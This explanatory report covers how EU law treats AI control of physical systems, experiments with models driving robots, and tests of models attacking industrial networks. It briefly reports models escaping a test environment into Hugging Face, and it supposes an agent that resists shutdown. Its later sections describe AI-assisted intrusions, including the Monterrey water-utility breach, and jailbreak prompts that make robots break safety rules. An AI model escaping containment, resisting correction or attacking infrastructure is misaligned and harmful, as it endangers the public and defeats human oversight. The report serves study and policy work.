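# Control of physical systems as a systemic-risk capability under the EU AI Act

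## The legal texts: where the wording came from and what it requires

EU law treats an AI model's ability to control physical systems (robots, vehicles, industrial equipment or infrastructure) as a possible source of systemic risk. The category of systemic risk comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services such as a recruitment tool. A separate chapter covers the large models that developers build such products on, and the wording about physical systems relates to that chapter.

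### Definitions in the Act

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the benchmark changes as those models improve.

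The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms from the model's developer to the business using it. A robot injuring one worker would probably not meet this definition.

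Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A provider can contest the presumption. The experts who drafted the safety rules for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under them, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Because the threshold measures only computation, a language model that has never controlled a machine can cross it, while a smaller model built to steer robot arms may stay below it.

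Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including their sources; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Control of physical systems appears in Recital 110, not in these provisions. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, where legislators explain their reasons. They guide courts and officials in interpreting the articles but create no duties of their own.

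### From the White House to Recital 110

The phrase "the capacity to control physical systems" comes from voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the US government in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies agreed to carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to find out what harm a model can do, and to give significant attention to five topics. One topic was the effects of an AI system using tools or interacting with other systems, expressly including the capacity to control physical systems. The commitment covered only generative models more powerful than the most advanced models of the time, for which the document gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples. Physical control therefore entered policy as something to test for in future models, without a claim that existing models were capable of it.

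Three months later the G7 governments published their own voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. They kept the American phrase but added "and interfere with critical infrastructure" and placed the whole item under "Risks to health and/or Safety".

EU legislators adopted the longer phrase but not the heading. The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, gives "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" as an example of the "effects of interaction and tool use". A missing comma suggests that the legislators worked directly from the G7 text. The White House document has "design, acquisition, or use" in its passage on weapons, but the G7 code and the recital both omit the first comma. The recital also repeats, nearly word for word, a G7 item about chain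 reactions that could affect an entire city.

Without the heading, the recital still covers health and safety, since its opening sentence includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. But dropping the heading changed the classification of physical control from the harm that might follow, as the G7 had it, to how the harm might come about, and the recital lists it between offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication. The legislators attributed the whole list to "international approaches", so the recital records a concern that others had raised and contains no finding about what models can do.

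One ambiguity remained in all three versions. "Capacity" sounds like a property of the model, but the texts give it as an example of what happens when a model uses tools, which depends on what someone has connected to it. The Code of Practice eventually divided the idea into two parts.

### Three drafts and a final text

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from around 1,000 stakeholders. The placement of physical control in the text changed with every version.

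The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., November 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Its list of dangerous capabilities included autonomy, self-replication and long-horizon planning, but not control of physical systems. Critical infrastructure appeared only among further topics that providers who sign the Code "may" consider. The draft also listed access to tools as a risk factor, but its only example of a tool was other models.

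The next version followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed "harm from model control of physical systems" among additional risks that signatories would commit to considering. It grouped this risk with major accidents and interference with critical infrastructure, under infrastructure and system reliability. It also added access to physical systems and infrastructure to the model's affordances, meaning things a model can do because of how someone deploys it. The list of capabilities still omitted physical control.

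The same draft contains the fullest published account of how the drafters chose the main risks, which by then numbered five. Some of their tests came from the Act's definition and some from the nature of a harm, such as its speed or irreversibility. Three more were practical:

- *Coverage*: major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
- *Assessability*: methods exist, or could reasonably be developed, for model providers to assess it meaningfully.
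- *Established practice*: existing work by providers, scientists or others has shown that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

These tests may explain why physical control never reached the main list, but this is an inference, because the drafters' notes do not go through the rejected risks one by one. If they do explain it, coverage looks like the weakest explanation. The drafters named the Hiroshima code as one of the frameworks that count, and it mentions physical control, though only as an example inside one item, which they may have found insufficient. The other two tests fit better, because how much harm a model can do through a machine depends heavily on the machine, and the model's provider may know little about it.

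The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), dated 11 March 2025, made the largest change. It moved physical control from the list of additional risks to the list of capabilities, where "Capability to control physical systems" became the thirteenth and last item. Physical control thus changed from a harm to consider into a model property that might contribute to harm. Access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, stayed among the affordances. The drafters cautioned in a note that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses, and that having one does not make a model a systemic risk.

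The drafters also deleted the practical tests, reasoning that such considerations may change and may depend on the individual signatory. They cut the main list to four risks, writing that some serious risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and pointed to the Act's chapters on AI systems and to EU law on data protection, digital services and digital markets. This explanation clearly fits large-scale discrimination, which they had just removed from the main list. It is unclear whether they were also thinking of physical systems such as pumps and robots.

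*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) appeared in its final form on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter kept "capabilities to control physical systems" as the last capability listed, now fourteenth because a new item on fundamental rights was added above it (Appendix 1.3.1). Access to physical systems remained the first item in the list of affordances and other sources (Appendix 1.3.3). The neighbouring capability, tool use, now covered "hardware or software", whereas the March draft covered only software, so it overlaps with physical control. Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified systemic risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Physical control is not one of them, and whether it should have been is disputed.

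### What signatories have to do

The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that, alone or with others, might give rise to such a risk. Capabilities and affordances are separate sources. For example, cutting the network cable between a model and a machine removes the affordance but not the capability.

A source of risk does not trigger an assessment by itself. Under Measure 2.1, the four specified risks go onto each signatory's list automatically. To find others, a signatory compiles candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate and decides which ones are systemic. Physical control is one of the sources to consider when examining a candidate,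 so a provider that never treats an infrastructure accident as a serious candidate can leave the capability almost entirely unexamined.

Before placing a model on the market, each signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report describing how it searched all five types of risk. This should help the Office spot a superficial search. But the Code also allows more latitude for risks outside the four specified risks. A signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for each specified risk, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, but it may use different acceptance criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

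Once a risk is on the list, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to draw out the model's full abilities and at least match the expected conditions of use, for instance by giving it equivalent tool access. Those conditions include integrations that are planned or considered for the model. Evaluators must also look at how people already use similar models, where the signatory knows of such uses and cannot exclude them for its own model. Testing a model only in a chat window would fall short if it were intended for use with industrial controllers. However, these requirements depend on what the provider knows about its customers' plans.

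Samwald and colleagues treat a change in deployment after release as grounds for updating the report to the AI Office if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Their examples include access to additional tools and new integrations into AI systems.

The incident rules are the one place where infrastructure gets the strictest treatment in the Code. Measure 9.3 sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

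| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident to the AI Office even if its model was only indirectly involved, or if there is only a reasonable suspicion of a causal link. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These duties apply even if the provider had not identified the risk beforehand under Measure 2.1.

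### Enforcement, signatories and revision

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

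The evaluation unit may have too few staff to use these powers. It had 36 when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's drafters had called for an AI safety unit of 100. News of incidents may also not reach the EU by the intended route. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

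Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and must therefore show compliance by other means. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

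As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission still presented the July 2025 text, with no sign of a revision. The drafters had recommended a review about every two years, so the first would be due in mid-2027. Until the text is amended, physical control remains fourteenth on the list of capabilities and is not on the list of four.

### A worked example: the pumping station

Suppose a water utility buys a software agent that runs on a frontier model and authorizes it to change settings at a pumping station. The agent reads pressure and tank levels, then adjusts pump speeds and valves through the station's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run the physical process. Each of these facts corresponds to an item in the Code's lists.

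| Fact about the station | Kind of source | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The model can work out which setting to change and issue a correct command | Capability | Appendix 1.3.1, items 13 and 14 |
| The model sometimes misreads a sensor | Propensity (a tendency of the model) | Appendix 1.3.2, item 6 |
| Its commands reach the pumps | Affordance | Appendix 1.3.3, item 1 |
| No operator approves each change | Affordance or context | Appendix 1.3.3, item 4 |
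| Many other utilities use the same model | Affordance or context | Appendix 1.3.3, item 8 |

Which specified risk applies depends on how the harm occurs. If criminals use the model to mount sophisticated attacks on water companies at scale, the risk is cyber offence, whose definition expressly includes attacks on critical infrastructure. If the agent resists correction and the operators cannot reliably shut it down, the risk is loss of control. A station that also doses chlorine could conceivably fall under the chemical heading, which covers accidents as well as attacks, though the drafters' explanation of that heading is about weapons and dangerous materials.

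The agent could also burst a water main by accident, by misreading a sensor and raising the pressure, and an operator could then switch it off without difficulty. None of the four specified risks fits this case well. The provider would have to identify it under the open part of Measure 2.1, as a risk to safety and to critical infrastructure, and then decide whether it is systemic. A failure at a single station is probably not systemic, because the damage is local and a faulty conventional controller could have caused it. It might be systemic if hundreds of utilities relied on the same model and one update gave all of them the same fault. Even then, the provider would have to judge whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and reasonable people could differ on that.

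If the provider identifies the risk, Appendix 3.2 calls for a test that gives the model comparable access. The most sensible way to do this is on a simulated station where the model can change settings and evaluators can watch the consequences. A provider that doesn't know of the utility or any similar use may have no reason to build such a simulation.

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved in the burst, which may be well after the water stops. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. If a city's supply returns the same evening, the disruption is serious but hardly irreversible, so the provider would instead have ten days to report if someone died, or fifteen for serious injury or damage to property. If there was no such harm, the failure may count only as a near miss. Signatories to the Code should take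 account of relevant information about near misses, but there is no separate deadline for them.

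## Controlled experiments: models that direct robots and vehicles

A general-purpose model can direct a machine either by planning a task and leaving the movements to other software, or by outputting the movements itself.

### Planning and moving

*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early planner, Google's SayCan of April 2022. A person gives the robot a task, such as cleaning up a spill. The language model breaks the task into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and a separate program turns each step into motion. In newer systems, the model also receives camera images while the robot works, so it can choose the next step based on how the last one went. The model contributes general knowledge, such as the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag, and the ability to change a plan. It adds no physical skill, so the planner cannot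 open a drawer unless someone has written or trained a function for doing so.

The other approach uses a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the approach's breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. The developers took a language model that could already process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. At each step, RT-2 outputs numbers that give the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm. The robot's controllers turn these numbers into joint movements, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats.

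This training gives models the physical skill that a planner lacks, but that skill tends not to extend far beyond the demonstrations. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) note in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* that such models typically need examples of each task and often perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

The most advanced robots normally combine the two approaches, according to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind introduced one example, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). One model plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks their progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. A smaller version runs on the robot itself. DeepMind can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

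In either case, the hardware and its low-level controllers limit what the model can do. Most commercial robot dogs can use a ready-made walking controller that accepts commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. A model that works through this controller can steer the dog into a wall but cannot change how it moves its legs. A legged robot also needs a controller faster than a language model to keep its balance. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) puts the language models it tested at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 a second.

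### The same model with different controls

Anthropic published the study by Berman and colleagues in July 2026. They connected twelve models from several companies to simulated robots, and some of the models to a real robot dog. They also varied how much of the work other software did. Most settings had 35 trials per model, and the main kitchen tasks had 200. For direct control of the legged robots, they paused the simulation while the model computed its next command, so those results show what the models could do if their response time didn't matter.

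| What the model outputs | What other software supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands or a control program for a humanoid | No trained walking controller | No model got the robot to stand up from the floor |
| Hand movements for a robot arm | Conversion into joint movements | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| Hand movements, with a cursor that reports objects and distances | Conversion and measurement | 32% on ten kitchen tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 6% without the cursor |
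| Speed and direction for a robot dog | A trained walking controller | Best average score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

The cursor made Claude Mythos Preview about five times as successful without any change to the model. An evaluator who left it out would have found that the model could barely use the arm. This complicates the Code of Practice's distinction between capabilities and affordances, because a test always measures a mixture of the two. Berman and colleagues conclude that assessments of a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robotic system.

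Adding a planner to a movement model does not always help. On 40 standard kitchen tasks, every language model that supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, did worse than MolmoAct on its own. Claude Mythos Preview did worse on these tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode correct movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to complete a significant share, although each model had just 36 trials. The planner seems to help mainly where the movement model lacks training.

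### Results since September 2026

The July figures for direct control are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and users soon found that it could specify a gripper's exact positions, whereas earlier general-purpose models had mostly given high-level instructions. Williams reports that the model briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of models built for robots.

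Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra steered the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose among ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. In July, more ready-made control had usually led to better results, so a stronger model may perform worse with an interface that helped a weaker one.

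One company's setup is weak evidence for a figure as high as 90%. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports 48% on part of RoboDojo, with Astra working alongside a vision-language-action model. Astra is also slow and expensive as a robot controller. It pauses for seconds between movements, and each of Toropov's attempts cost about $5. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton whom Williams interviewed, doubts that such models will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes.

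The broadest recent test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1. In July, no model could get this type of humanoid off the floor, though the tasks were different. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, the model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

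GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes in playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every run that required only navigation. But in a combined 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

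Google DeepMind has reported higher reliability on a narrower job. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), its newest system directed a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, so the figure is hard to compare with a person's or a conventional robot's. The new model also succeeded at some laboratory tasks that its predecessor had failed every time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

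Few of these tests involve vehicles. Williams mentions a demonstration of Astra driving a car in a parking lot, which is very different from driving in traffic.

### Connecting to an unfamiliar machine

A model can move a machine only after someone connects the two, and Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model helps people do this. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts were randomly split into two teams that each tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed.

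Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors, where the team without Claude got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the experiment had only two teams and lasted one day. The participants used Claude daily in their jobs, so losing it may have slowed that team more than it would slow other people.

At that time Claude could not do the tasks alone. Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of them with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. Over three trials, the model averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds for four tasks that had taken the Claude team 181 minutes and the other team 361 minutes. It still could not bring the ball back under control. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills, so a provider that does no robotics work could release a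 model with the same ability.

The experiment shows that once a person grants access, the rest of the work of connecting a model to a robot may take minutes. It does not show that a model can seize a machine by itself, because a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot dog and approved each command. Technical difficulty used to give some protection against people carelessly connecting models to machines, but that protection is weakening.

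### Errors and misuse

A machine can cause harm because the model misperceives its surroundings, because it judges them badly, or because someone wants the harm.

Models often misperceive their surroundings in tests with real robots. Berman and colleagues had a Claude model walk a robot dog through an office using camera images with a crosshair drawn on them. The model identified a small bin ahead, concluded from the crosshair that the bin was off to one side, and walked the dog into it. The dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the dog charging at the glass. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

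Butter-Bench gave similar results a year earlier. Its developer, Andon Labs, tested only the planning model, not low-level control, and found that people still did better. Digitimes describes the robot as small and wheeled, and cites misjudging terrain and falling down stairs as examples of how such models fail.

A model makes an error of judgement when it has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. It also cites Sermanet and colleagues, who used real-world data to develop safety rules for robots, or "robot constitutions", and matching tests.

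ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada calls the new planner DeepMind's safest robotics model so far in following safety constraints and responding to people nearby, but the announcement includes no scores.

People make errors of judgement too. During the first Project Fetch, the Claude team instructed its robot dog to move at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone. The robot had followed its instructions, so better perception would have helped only if some part of the system had been allowed to override them.

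Deliberate misuse requires different tests, because a model that behaves safely by default may still be manipulated into unsafe behaviour. As Perlo and colleagues note, researchers have bypassed the safeguards on model-driven robots in tests. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark contains several hundred prompts designed to make a robot break its safety rules. 凤凰网 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, while the planner from Gemini Robotics 2 resisted 82%. That is a large improvement, and only a handful of prompts succeeded against Argon. The average is less reassuring against an attacker, who can keep reusing one prompt that works. Argon's score also does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the movement model that DeepMind released at the same time.

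### One model in many machines

Nearly all of these experiments involve one machine at a time, usually in a simulation or a laboratory. A single robot dog dragging a bin is not a systemic risk, which under the AI Act requires harm that can spread at scale. However, many machines may soon run on the same model, so one fault could appear in all of them.

Isola (2026) writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that robots today mostly run onboard models that engineers have adapted to each type of machine, so putting AI into a robot takes deliberate effort. A large language model in the cloud needs no such adaptation, only access to the robot's sensors and motors. A car could then be as easy to control as a factory arm, and a software update could connect the model to devices that had no AI the day before. Isola adds that the link between model and machine could be vulnerable to hacking.

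Developers are already making these connections easier. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way to link language models to laboratory and factory equipment. The company estimates that the standard cuts integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). But the standard works with any company's model, so it could also make fleets more varied if equipment owners choose different models or switch between them.

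Whether a shared model creates systemic risk depends on whether its failures coincide. If 1,000 robots each attempt a task with a 4% failure rate, the rate implied by DeepMind's factory test, an average of 40 will fail per round. When the failures are independent, the number stays close to 40 and almost never exceeds 60. When every failure has a common cause, all 1,000 robots fail together in about one round out of 25, and none fail in the other rounds. Testing a single robot can measure the 4% rate, but not whether failures coincide across the fleet.

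Some indirect evidence suggests that models share failures. Artificial Analysis tested models from different companies, and all of them failed at laundry and nearly always failed at loading the dishwasher. If models from different developers share weaknesses, copies of one model should share even more. But such weaknesses are easy to discover before deployment, and a factory wouldn't buy a robot that always fails at its job. The more dangerous faults are those that testing misses, such as errors that come from a later update or appear only in rare conditions.

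Even then, the machines might not all do the same damage. They have different bodies, surroundings and low-level controllers, and some can stop on their own when a person comes close. A bad command that topples a humanoid might do nothing to an arm bolted to a bench. Local safeguards help less if the fault is in an update that all the machines receive, or if the harm comes from many machines stopping at once, as it could in a hospital or a port.

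Evidence on the size of such fleets is also lacking. China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of global demand, but Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, cautions that these figures mostly cover conventional machines. Data on robots that run on general models are limited, and most such systems are still in research, pilot projects or early commercial use. Liu therefore treats economies of scale from shared models as possible but unproven. Capital costs, safety certification and installation at each site will slow the spread. Once companies overcome those obstacles, however, software updates could change a whole fleet faster than regulators can respond.

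Researchers could test the argument before large fleets exist by running many different simulated machines on one model, introducing the same fault or unusual condition, and counting how many machines fail at once and how many are stopped in time by their own controllers. None of the experiments described here did this. They provide good evidence that general-purpose models can now control machines, but almost no evidence about how far a single failure would spread.

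## Tests and incidents: models and critical infrastructure

In the robot experiments, a person always connected the model to the machine. The owners of waterworks, power grids and factories try to keep outsiders away from the controls. A model can still end up directing the equipment if an attacker uses it to break in or the operator connects it on purpose.

### From the office network to the pumps

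These plants run on operational technology (OT). At a waterworks, sensors measure pressure, flow and tank levels. Small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors many times a second and switch pumps and valves according to a stored program. Operators monitor the process and change settings through supervisory software. The company also has an office network for email, billing and staff records. Security engineers try to keep this network separate from the OT, but managers want production data and technicians want to work remotely, so there are usually some links between the two.

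An attacker who starts outside the company has to get through roughly five stages:

1. entering the office network, for instance with a stolen password;
2. exploring that network and gaining wider access to it;
3. crossing into the OT network through one of the links;
4. gaining the ability to send commands to the controllers;
5. changing the physical process enough to cause harm.

An attacker mostly faces computing problems until they can send commands, but causing physical harm also takes engineering knowledge. Someone who can close a valve has to know what the valve does, how quickly the pressure will respond and whether a second pipe will carry the water instead. Protective devices are another obstacle. A safety interlock shuts equipment down when a measurement leaves its safe range, and a mechanical relief valve opens under pressure regardless of any software command. Operators may also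 notice strange readings and run the plant by hand. Stopping a plant is easier than damaging it, though, because operators who no longer trust their screens may shut it down themselves.

Attacking operational technology (OT) takes expertise and effort, which has often discouraged hackers. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI is greatly lowering that barrier, while also giving defenders new ways to secure these systems.

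### Simulated attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network that evaluators build for models to attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders planted a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted path.

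In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months working on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

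The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Despite its name, Zero Energy appears to contain no power plant or other industrial equipment. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) calls it an "enterprise network" and mentions no industrial controllers. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), it simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The result is therefore evidence about moving through an office network, before an attacker has any contact with OT.

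AISI has a separate range for industrial control, called Cooling Tower. Scores on it rose quickly in 2026, as they did on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

| Models | The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | Cooling Tower (industrial control, 7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 | Best run reached 22 steps | Best run reached 3 steps |
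| Claude Mythos Preview, results from May 2026 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives the figures for the seven older models. On the industrial range, even the newest of them averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the Mythos Preview results. That model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, so it is capable of the attack, but its reliability is uncertain because a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit that result.

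Scores also depend on how much computation the evaluator allows. AISI's researchers found that performance rises log-linearly with the computation a model uses during the attack, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of completed steps. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved results by up to 59%. The researchers saw no levelling off, so an attacker who uses more computation than the evaluators did might get further.

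On the other hand, AISI's ranges have started with the attacker already inside the network. Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model that breaks into a hardened company network every time would probably also succeed more than three times in ten on Cooling Tower, since an industrial attack includes ordinary network steps, but Zero Energy cannot confirm that.

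The test that came closest to a physical effect took place in an isolated OT laboratory run by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that frontier models achieved all eight of the firm's attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes. The models did not know the industrial systems beforehand and changed their approach when blocked. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that they reached the control network just over 16 minutes after a break-in at the network's outer edge.

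Moving the arm shows that the models could send working commands to real equipment. It is weaker evidence that they could damage a plant, because moving an arm takes little knowledge of an industrial process and a laboratory has no operators monitoring the equipment for problems. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it has some commercial interest in alarming results, although that doesn't make the results wrong.

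Some tests measure how much a model helps a human attacker. Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities, according to a report covered in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). The ability to adapt during an attack predates the 2026 models. In a simulation Anthropic ran in summer 2025 as part of its work on protecting infrastructure, one of the tools supplied to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and the model switched to a different known technique.

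### The intrusion in Monterrey

In one unusually well-documented incident, unknown attackers broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which serves roughly five million people (Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026)). Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' material. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, then examined more than 350 files related to the utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

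Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives enough detail to distinguish the attackers' work from the models'. The attackers compromised the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information across it. Claude wrote, tested and revised most of the attack tools, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

The attackers had not set out to target OT and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems, identified its function without being told, and rated it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, prepared a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers entered the OT environment by any other route. They had gained wide access to office systems and stolen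 data, but they never got control of the pumps, and there was no sign of physical effects. The Code of Practice's two-day reporting rule makes the same distinction, covering disruption of infrastructure but not access alone.

A single password protected the server, and it held. This is reassuring for Monterrey but poor evidence that models cannot cross into operational technology, since another utility might have left the default password in place.

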